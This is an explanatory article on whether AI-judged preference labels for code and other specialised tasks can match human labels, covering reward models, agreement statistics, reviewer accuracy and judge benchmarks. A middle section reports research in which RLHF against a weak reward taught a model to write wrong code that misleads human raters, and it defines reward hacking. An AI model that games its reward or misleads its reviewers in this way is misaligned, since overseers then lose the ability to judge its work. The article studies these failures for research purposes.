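# Can AI-generated preference labels match human labels in code generation and other specialised tasks?

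## What is a preference label, and what would it mean for an AI's label to match a human's?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same request is better. The request might be a question about tax law or the specification of a Python function, and the answers usually come from one language model sampled twice or from two different models. AI developers collect these labels in very large numbers to train models to give the kind of answer that is preferred, and to rank finished models. At first, almost all the labels came from people. Many now come from other language models, which cost far less. This practice has spread to programming, mathematics, medicine and law, where it can take an expert to tell which answer is better.

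Whether AI labels can replace human labels depends on what the labels need to do. An AI's label can match a programmer's when both are wrong, or differ because the programmer made a mistake. A set of labels with many errors may still train a good model. "As good as human labels" could therefore refer to agreement with humans, correctness, or the quality of the trained model, so it helps to look first at how labels are used.

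### From a choice to a training signal

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied an influential early version to video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and judged which came closer to the desired behaviour. They could pick a clip, call the two equal or decline to compare them, and typically took three to five seconds. The researchers recorded a pick with all the weight on one clip and a tie with the weight split evenly, and left out pairs that the contractor could not compare. RLHF for language models uses written answers instead of clips.

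A model in training produces far more answers than anyone will ever compare. Developers therefore use the labels to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns the difference between them into the probability that the labeller chooses A. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead for A of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and four points 98%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeller's choice. If A leads by one point, the penalty is 0.31 when the labeller chose A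 and 1.31 when the labeller chose B. In the second case, the next adjustment lowers A's score and raises B's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. Adding ten points to every score would not change any of the predicted probabilities.

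In the last step, the model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the model being trained towards answers that score well. No labeller looks at these answers. If the reward model has learned a mistake, the model being trained can get high scores by exploiting it instead of doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

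Consistent labelling errors do much more damage here than random ones. Suppose that A is the better answer, but labellers choose it only 75% of the time because of random lapses. The best-fitting lead for A is then about 1.1 points, which is too small but in the right direction, and more labels will bring the estimate closer to that value. Suppose instead that labellers consistently choose the longer answer, and that B is longer. B then gets the higher score, and more labels of the same kind reinforce the error. Christiano and colleagues allowed for lapses by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. No comparable allowance exists for consistent mistakes, because the labels alone don't show that they are mistakes.

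### Where the AI judge comes in

An AI judge is a language model that a developer asks to compare, score or check answers. In the pipeline above, it replaces the person only in choosing between A and B. The resulting procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a name that comes from the AI company Anthropic. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote sixteen short principles and drew one at random for each comparison. A language model then received the conversation, the principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B), as a multiple-choice question. The researchers trained the reward model on the probabilities of both letters, a "soft" label such as 70–30, which worked much better than labels that gave all the weight to the more probable letter. When they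 had the judge reason step by step before choosing, it became almost certain of its choice every time, and they got better results by limiting its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

AI labels replaced human labels only for harmlessness, where the developers could write down what they wanted in a sentence or two. The AI judge supplied 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, people supplied 135,296 for helpfulness, and everything after the labelling stayed the same as in RLHF. This founding experiment did not test whether a model can tell working code from broken code.

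In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used models from Google's PaLM 2 family as judges. To counter position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, they showed the judges every pair of answers twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results.

Developers now also give judges, whether human or AI, a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for marking an answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Five items are hard rules, such as that the answer must name exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. The other five are looser principles, such as clear organisation. In one recipe for science questions, a language model writes seven to twenty weighted items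 per question, with negative weights for common errors. Marking two answers on the same rubric produces a preference label, because the answer with the higher total is preferred. Rubrics shift part of the difficulty of judging from the judge to whoever writes the rubric, which in the science recipe is a language model.

Much of the appeal of AI labels is their price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while an AI label costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he describes human labels as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels as "low-noise and high-bias". If he is right, the error in AI labels is mostly bias, which the Bradley-Terry fit cannot average out. But people reading code may share biases of their own, so the rule needs to be tested on their labels.

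### A third source of labels for code

Unlike an essay, code can be run, so a developer can label a pair of answers by running both against a set of tests and recording a preference for the one that passes. A preference recorded this way is called an execution label.

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Answer A is short, well named and neatly commented, but it doesn't account for the two middle values in a list of even length. Answer B is clumsy but handles that case correctly. A hurried reviewer may well choose A, and an AI judge might choose either. If the tests include an even-length list, A fails, B passes and the execution label goes to B. If they don't, both answers pass and the correct program ties with the faulty one. Adding more tests of this kind wouldn't reveal that A would be easier to maintain.

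Computing preference labels instead of asking people for them is as old as the modern pipeline. Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments a second time with a "synthetic oracle", a routine that labelled as preferred whichever clip had actually earned more reward in the game. They could do this because the game has a score. A test suite can score a program in a similar way, though less completely.

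### Three things that "match" can mean

**Agreement** is how often two labellers give the same label, whether or not it is right. **Accuracy** is how often a labeller's label matches a reference answer, which comes from a source the experiment treats as the truth, such as a test suite, a formal proof checker or a panel of experts. Matching can also refer to **training results**, meaning whether models trained on AI labels turn out as good as models trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues reported agreement and training results separately, measuring how often their judge agreed with people and how often people preferred the trained models' answers.

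For a question of taste, agreement may be all there is to measure. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) collected preferences between summaries, which have no answer key. Its hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. An AI judge that agreed with these people 75% of the time would agree with them about as often as their colleagues did. Human-human agreement, which is how often two people agree on the same items, is therefore the benchmark for AI judges' agreement with humans, and a figure such as 75% is hard to interpret without it.

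When a task has a right answer, it is better to measure whether an AI's labels are accurate than whether they match human preferences. JudgeBench, a test for AI judges described in the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), takes this approach. Its 350 pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code are labelled by objective correctness rather than human preference. The two measures can differ in practice. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that the preferences of AI judges of that time correlated closely with people's but only weakly with the results of benchmarks that have fixed reference answers.

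Neither reliably predicts training results. In some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, agents that learned from fallible human choices did better than agents trained on the true score, perhaps because the human choices produced a more instructive reward. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained stronger models on weaker models' labels and found larger gains where the two models differed more in their mistakes. Two equally accurate sets of labels might therefore teach the same model quite different amounts.

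### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose that each comparison has one right answer, that one labeller finds it with probability p and another with probability q, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, because with only two options two wrong labels must coincide. Their rate of agreement is therefore

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which is the formula that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use for comparing the errors of people and image-recognition programs. With accuracies of 90% and 80% it gives 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. At the top of the scale agreement comes almost free: two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items by independence alone, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out.

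If the two labellers' errors are not independent, their accuracies determine only a range for how often they agree. The labeller with 90% accuracy is wrong on 10% of the items, and the one with 80% accuracy is wrong on 20%. If the second labeller is also wrong on every item the first gets wrong, they agree on 90% of the items. If they are never wrong on the same item, they agree on 70%. The overlap in errors can affect agreement more than accuracy does, as in the example of four imaginary AI judges, each compared with the same human, who is right 75% of the time.

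| AI judge | Accuracy | Agreement with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 75% |
| Wrong on 10% of items, independently of the human | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong on 20% of items, all of which the human also gets wrong | 80% | 95% |
| Copies the human, errors included | 75% | 100% |

Anyone who chose among these judges by agreement would take the least accurate of the four. The same arithmetic also undoes the common idea that human-human agreement is a ceiling. Two people who agree 73% of the time, with equal accuracy and independent errors, must each be right about 84% of the time. A judge that never erred would agree with each of them on 84% of the items, well above their agreement with each other. (For summaries the calculation is only an illustration, since there may be no single right answer behind the disagreement.)

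Strong agreement between people also does not guarantee that they are right. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two annotators judged whether pairs of database entries referred to the same thing and agreed almost perfectly. Compared with the known answers, their joint verdict was right for every genuine match but for only 82.7% of the false ones.

### Cohen's kappa and shared errors

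Raw agreement also flatters labellers when one label is much commoner than the other. A lazy judge that passes every program will agree 80% of the time with a careful reviewer who passes 80% of them. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each labeller kept the same proportion of passes and failures but handed them out blindly:

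κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The lazy judge gets a kappa of zero. If two labellers each pass 80% of the programs in a test and agree on 85% of them, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. The same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if each labeller passed half the programs, and 0.17 if each passed 90%. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared an AI judge with six human annotators on whether chatbot answers broke the rules of a rubric. It reported 86.7% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between the humans. On the usual verbal scale, that kappa counts as "substantial", though the scale is based on its inventors' opinion rather than evidence.

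Kappa also doesn't measure whether labels are correct. A judge that copies a 75%-accurate human gets a kappa of 1. Where reference answers exist, Geirhos and colleagues address this by keeping kappa's formula but changing its baseline. They count an agreement when both labellers are right or both are wrong, and calculate the expected agreement from their accuracies, p and q, as pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The result measures whether the two labellers make the same mistakes. For the labellers with accuracies of 90% and 80% and independent errors, it is zero by construction, while the ordinary kappa is 0.48 on comparisons where each answer wins half the time. Readers therefore need to know which baseline a paper's kappa uses.

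AI judges, including recent models, often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with reference labels. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The standard correction for correlated votes is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, the three judges have the statistical weight of about 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker open-weight judges, with a correlation of 0.21, have the weight of about 3.5. On 300 safety comparisons from another dataset, the same three leading models averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote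 was right only 68% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that its AI judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels.

A second AI judge agreeing with the first is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the independence formula should be used only as a baseline for detecting shared errors, not as a prediction. Measuring how far the errors overlap, and identifying which judge made them, requires at least a small set of items with trustworthy labels. For code, experienced programmers are the obvious people to supply those labels, but their accuracy also needs to be established.

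## How accurate are human raters of code?

To measure how often programmers judge code correctly, researchers need programs whose faults they already know. They can plant a bug and see whether a reviewer finds it, or compare the reviewer's verdict with the results of a thorough test suite. Two studies from 2024, one using each approach, found that reviewers did worse than their experience would suggest.

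### Planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to label ChatGPT's training data. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. For each program, they wrote a critique listing the problems they found. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline a task, but did so only 4% of the time, usually because the task was broken or not in English. The critiques took a median of about 50 minutes to write, whereas Christiano's contractors spent only seconds on each comparison.

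Contractors created the bugs by editing programs that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. A second contractor, ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT (a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques) then each reviewed the altered program.

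Both AI critics caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Other contractors, who were shown a description of the bug but not told who had written each critique, preferred the AI critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The researchers read the human critiques to find out why, and found it was mainly because people working alone made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the Python libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to spot. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely beat the models, but considered these contractors representative of the experienced ones who labelled ChatGPT's data.

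Planted bugs may differ from the mistakes that models make on their own, so the researchers also used programs in which a human rater had already pointed out a clear error. This set favours people because it includes only bugs that a person had caught. Raters still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. That figure measures raters' preferences, which could partly reflect style, rather than the share of bugs that CriticGPT found.

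The AI critics also invented bugs and complained about trivial details much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. In one example, a user had asked for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir", and ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly objected that files in a directory with a similar name, such as "/safedir-old", would pass the check, but it exaggerated the seriousness of other issues in the same critique.

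Contractors who started from a draft by CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than they did alone. Their critiques also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but were no more comprehensive. The contractors often deleted the model's comments but less often added new ones, which would explain both results, since deleting comments removes false alarms but can't reveal a missed bug. When critiques are used to produce labels, missed bugs can leave faulty programs rated too highly, and invented bugs can lower the ratings of correct ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between missed and invented bugs would produce the best training data.

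### Rechecking "flawless" answers

The same team used CriticGPT to recheck ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

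The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so we can't conclude that critiques quadruple the number of errors found. If the critic flagged a quarter of all the answers it read, the two methods would downgrade the same 6% of the total. Reading a list of complaints might also make a reviewer harsher. Most of these answers did not involve code, so the result is better evidence about human ratings in general than about code review. It does show that paid contractors can give top ratings to answers with serious problems, and McAleese and colleagues counted hundreds of such errors.

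The study also measured how consistently contractors judged the critiques. They agreed fairly well on whether a critique mentioned a bug that someone had already described to them. On ordinary code with low ratings and no such description, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on comparisons from unaltered code performed much worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspected that the inconsistent labels were the cause.

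One smaller experiment used the task closest to preference labelling. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early AI critic made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to find suitable pairs, so the experiment shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are. CodePrefBench, a benchmark of paired programs, gives a broader measure of how well developers choose.

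### Ten minutes per program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used test results as the reference answer. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic tasks with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. The raters were ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. The researchers had hired twenty raters and dropped those who cheated or made careless mistakes in a training round.

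Each student had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write test cases and run the code. A fully confident verdict earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. The students still misjudged 31.3% of the programs from the researchers' starting model, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The correlations in the study suggest that the students often made the same mistakes. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another, but only 0.49 with the full test results. If their errors had been independent, their verdicts would have had a correlation of only about 0.24 with one another (0.49 × 0.49). Programs written after the training described below misled many of the students, which may partly explain the shared errors. Still, these raters don't fit Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias. A majority vote among them would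 have repeated many of their mistakes.

A very simple rule could also predict the students' verdicts. In a pilot study, students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore simulated a hurried human rater by approving any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem (those that the starting model's programs passed most often). The simulated verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the students' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between the students themselves.

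The researchers then trained the model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, with this imitation as the reward. The trained model's programs were hardly more likely to be correct, but the students approved them 14.3 percentage points more often. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Their false-positive rate, the share of wrong programs that they accepted, rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Nine of the ten students made more errors than before, although they spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

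### Why optimising against a weak rater makes the rater weaker

A rater can become less accurate without changing, because training changes the programs being rated. For example, if 60 of 100 programs are wrong and a quick check catches 42 of those but passes the other 18, its false-positive rate is 30%. If training then changes 20 of the 42 so that they pass the check but are still wrong, the rate rises to 63%.

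If the 20 programs are now correct, 40 wrong ones remain and the check still accepts 18 of them. The false-positive rate rises to 45%, but only because fewer programs are wrong. If training has removed only the symptoms that the check could detect, all 60 programs are still wrong and the check accepts 38 of them, a false-positive rate of 63%. Both outcomes earn the same reward, so the model will tend towards whichever is easier to learn.

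Wen and colleagues' results look like the harmful version, because approval rose far more than correctness did. They also calculated the false-positive rate only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so real fixes can't explain the increase.

Training made wrong programs harder for students to detect. Before training, these programs typically failed the first test that a student wrote. Afterwards, they could pass all three to five of a student's tests. One student was certain that a program was correct because it passed four tests, although it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The wrong programs also contained fewer of the errors that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so students had trouble following the logic and relied more on their own tests, which the programs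 tended to pass.

As a control, the researchers trained the model on the full APPS tests instead of the two easy ones. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the easy tests. This supports the explanation that the weak reward, more than training itself, produced the misleading programs.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a reanalysis on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives reasons to doubt the size of the effect. It found that the training code cut off about 30% of the programming problems partway through their descriptions and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens (roughly, word fragments). A model that can't read the whole problem may still pass two easy tests, and a length limit might encourage dense, unreadable code. Wen and colleagues had reported a similar effect on questions about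 long stories, where the cuts were much more severe. When the reanalysis gave a newer model and its reward model the full stories in one version of that task, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating.

The reanalysis did not repeat the programming training or the human ratings, so it leaves the 45.7% open to doubt without providing a better figure. In the control run, the model learned to write more correct programs when the reward was better. If that run used the same limits, this is evidence that the cuts don't explain everything.

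The experiment was also narrow, using a small model, ten students and short contest problems. An experienced engineer given an hour might have caught many of the errors, but extra time and experience don't guarantee accuracy. McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent about five times as long on each program and still missed planted bugs that AI critics caught.

### Professional developers and AI-written code

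Evidence from 2025 and 2026 confirms that a single review is an unreliable label even when the reviewer is an expert, but it gives little idea of how many bugs experts miss. The clearest result comes from a study by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used open-source Python projects, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by AI models released between 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted, and did not tell the maintainers where each patch came from.

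The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which their own projects had already adopted. With 47 patches, the margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points either way. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, as they would in everyday work. A rejection doesn't prove that either the original reviewer or the new one was wrong about whether the code works. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, and METR attributes part of the disagreement to subjective judgement over the last details, which can include style.

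AI patches should also be judged against the 68% acceptance rate for human patches that had already passed review, because otherwise some of the reviewers' inconsistency would look like a fault in the models. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, the model does half as well as that human code. After adjusting its results in this way, METR still found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests.

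Experts disagree about smaller judgements too. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, three experts labelled each of 60 review comments as a bug report, a valid suggestion or noise. Each pair of experts agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments. A reviewer's accuracy score on such a task therefore depends heavily on whose labels are used as the reference.

AI assistance has helped professionals less than the results with CriticGPT might suggest. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. The AI reviews had drawn their attention to different parts of the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial from late 2024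 in which engineers took 5.5% longer over their reviews when they could see fixes suggested by AI. Their feedback indicated that they felt obliged to check those fixes as well. CriticGPT's contractors reviewed short, self-contained programs with known bugs, where it may be much easier to benefit from an AI critique.

Reviewers seem to put extra work into AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers and found that AI authorship changed how they divided their time, with writing feedback becoming a lower priority. Neither result shows whether these changes help reviewers catch more errors.

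However, a growing share of code changes receives no human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as its developers adopted AI tools. The share of code changes that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance, but the company accepted them as often as other changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most changes written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review.

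*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that changes with traces of AI use were less likely to have had a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it came from a small number of very active accounts. The drop in review may therefore not always be a response to AI authorship. A record that a project accepted a piece of code no longer implies that a person judged it, so anyone who collects such records as human preference labels would need to check whether a person reviewed the code.

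## Can AI judges tell correct code from incorrect code as well as developers can?

Reviewers' mistakes weaken the case for human labels only if AI judges make fewer mistakes. Comparing the two requires developers and models to judge the same programs, with reference answers that come from neither group. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison on its own benchmark, CodePrefBench. The developers were better than every model at picking the correct program, but the best models were better at picking the more efficient or more secure one. Those models date from 2024, and judges that reason at length before answering have since become much more accurate.

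### Developers and models on the same pairs

CodePrefBench consists of 1,364 pairs of Python programs. In 660 pairs, one program passes an extensive set of tests and the other fails. In 352 pairs, both programs work, but one needs fewer processor instructions. In 207 pairs, a static analyser, which scans source code for dangerous patterns without running it, detects a vulnerability in only one program. The remaining 145 pairs are labelled by which program developers would rather use, so they have no reference answer based on a test or measurement.

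Eighteen developers labelled the pairs. Two-thirds had computer science degrees and 95% had more than two years of programming experience. Three of them judged each pair, and Liu and colleagues took the majority verdict. If the developers or a model ended up with a tie, it counted as half right.

| Judge | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, majority vote | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
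| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9% | 78.3% | 99.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 65.8% | 81.2% | 99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8% | 79.9% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.2% | 79.5% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.5% | 71.9% | 90.3% |

The developers were 16 percentage points more accurate than the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, at judging whether code was correct. The smallest models did no better than chance.

Ties account for much of this lead. The developers picked the correct program in 75.5% of pairs, picked the wrong one in 5.7% and called the other 18.8% ties. Llama 3.1 405B picked the correct program in 66.2% and the wrong one in 28.4%. The difference in wrong picks matters more for training than the headline scores, because a wrong label teaches a reward model to prefer incorrect code, while a tie does little harm.

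The developers' 84.9% is also the score of a panel. If each of three people is right with probability p and their errors are independent, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Ignoring ties, a panel could reach 85% if each member were right about 75% of the time. Developers who tended to make the same mistakes, as Wen and colleagues' students did, would gain less from voting, so their individual accuracy would have to be closer to 85%. An AI judge that replaces a single reviewer may therefore need less than 84.9% accuracy to match that reviewer.

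### Why the developers did so badly on security

The developers called 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure. Those ties earned half credit, which accounted for 37 of the developers' 59.7 points. When they chose a program, they were right about 87% of the time, and they picked the vulnerable one in only about 3% of all pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro also lost points by calling more than half of the pairs ties, even though it was told to give a definite answer.

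Giving a tie half credit is reasonable, since a guess would earn the same on average. Developers mostly saw no difference, so the 59.7% score does not mean that they preferred vulnerable code 40% of the time. Failing to see a difference is still a serious weakness in a labeller, because if three-quarters of the labels are ties, a reward model can learn little about security from them.

The security pairs also distort the overall comparison. Averaged over the three properties, Llama 3.1 405B scored 82.2% and the developers scored 73.2%. Without security, the developers scored higher, at 79.9% compared with 73.6% for the model.

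### Human-written answers and AI-written mistakes

CodePrefBench has a confound that affects both the correctness and security results. In the correctness pairs, people wrote all the correct programs and language models wrote all the incorrect ones, so a judge could do well by recognising human code without finding any bugs. In the security pairs, GPT-4o produced the secure program by repairing the vulnerable one. A judge that prefers AI-written code would therefore score lower on correctness and higher on security, which is roughly the pattern in the models' scores.

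Such a preference can't explain everything, because the better models still chose the human-written program in about two-thirds of the correctness pairs. But it makes the size of the 16-point gap and the near-perfect security scores uncertain. The developers may have had another advantage on correctness because, according to their notes, they could test programs by hand, while the models judged by reading.

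### What the labels cost

Three developers labelled each pair, spending an average of 7.8 minutes each, so a majority label took about 23 minutes of work. Correctness pairs took each developer 6.8 minutes, and efficiency and security pairs about nine. Liu and colleagues calculated a total cost of $6.10 per pair at California's minimum wage, but experienced programmers would usually cost more.

Llama 3.1 405B cost roughly six cents per pair, about a hundredth as much as the developers. The researchers also trained small models of their own as judges, using a method they call CodeFavor. One of these, with 12 billion parameters, cost about five thousandths of a cent per pair by the same estimate and averaged 76.9%, above the developers' 73.2%. Its labels were good for security and efficiency, but it scored only 58.0% on correctness, which is usually the most important property.

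### Judges that reason before they answer

The models in CodePrefBench came before the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and can check and revise their working as they go. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges, including both reasoning and non-reasoning models, on 5,352 pairs. The problems came from programming contests held between May 2023 and April 2025. In each pair for the main task, one program passed all the tests for its problem and the other failed at least one. Language models wrote both programs, which removes CodePrefBench's confound between human authorship and correctness.

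The judges could not run the programs or declare a tie. They saw each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. On the 2,103 pairs that tested code generation, every judge without long reasoning scored below 60%, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 58.3%. Among the reasoning models, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 82.0%. Even Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, reached 71.2% and beat 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically for judging. Most of the weaker judges also wrote an explanation before their verdict, so a short explanation was evidently not enough.

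Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on two related tasks, scoring 84.9% at choosing between attempted bug fixes and 79.5% at choosing between proposed test cases.

CodeJudgeBench has no developers' score to compare with the 82.0%, so it can't show how much of the 2024 gap had closed by then. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores allow a rough comparison of the two benchmarks. It scored 65.8% on CodePrefBench's correctness pairs, and an updated version scored 58.3% on CodeJudgeBench, which suggests that the newer pairs are harder. A judge that scores 82.0% on harder pairs would probably come close to the developers' 84.9% on the easier ones, and might well exceed it. Developers would probably also do worse on CodeJudgeBench's contest problems, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did on difficult problems.

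The best AI judges of mid-2025 had therefore probably closed most or all of the gap with a panel of developers on short, self-contained programs. This is an inference from results on different sets of problems, and confirming it would require testing both groups on the same pairs. The 82.0% figure also can't be assumed to hold for 2026 models, which could score higher or lower.

One reason for caution about newer models is that the code being judged also changes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the code, it judged 90.5% of pairs correctly if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but 72.9% if it had written them itself. Other judges were also less accurate on Gemini's programs. Jiang and colleagues kept a problem for a given model only if that model's attempts included both successes and failures. A stronger model solves the easy problems every time, so its pairs come from harder ones,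 and its mistakes may also be subtler. The same applies to a company training a strong model, because the useful comparisons come from problems the model solves only some of the time. The company would need to measure a judge's accuracy on that model's own code, since a score on a weaker model's programs could be far too high.

Judges also had trouble picking a correct program from several candidates. Jiang and colleagues collected five programs for each problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 81.9% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but in only 42.5% when it had written them itself.

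The judges' results also depended on how the programs were presented. For some judges, accuracy changed by up to 14% depending on whether the correct program came first or second, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. When ten open-weight reasoning models scored each program separately from one to five, and so didn't have to choose between them, they gave both programs the same score in 37–60% of pairs. The developers also often failed to separate the two programs on security when they didn't have to choose.

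### Rejecting correct programs

A forced choice between two programs also hides how strict a judge is, because a judge that would fail both still has to pick one and may pick the right one. Its strictness shows only when it has to pass or fail each program separately.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had one correct program and one containing a bug. The models read the task and a program, then answered whether the program met the requirement. A second version of the prompt also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

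The models rejected many correct programs, even when they only had to answer yes or no. The table shows the share of correct MBPP programs that each model rejected.

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
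| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

All five models rejected correct programs more often on all three sets of tasks when asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix than when asked for a verdict alone. Asking for a verdict and only an explanation had mixed effects, and Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs in that case.

GPT-4o's verdicts changed most between the simplest and longest prompts. With the simplest prompt, it rejected 184 correct MBPP programs and accepted 19 faulty ones. With the longest, it rejected 451 correct programs and accepted almost no faulty ones. The longest prompt therefore reduced missed bugs but lowered overall accuracy, measured on equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, from about 80% to about 56%.

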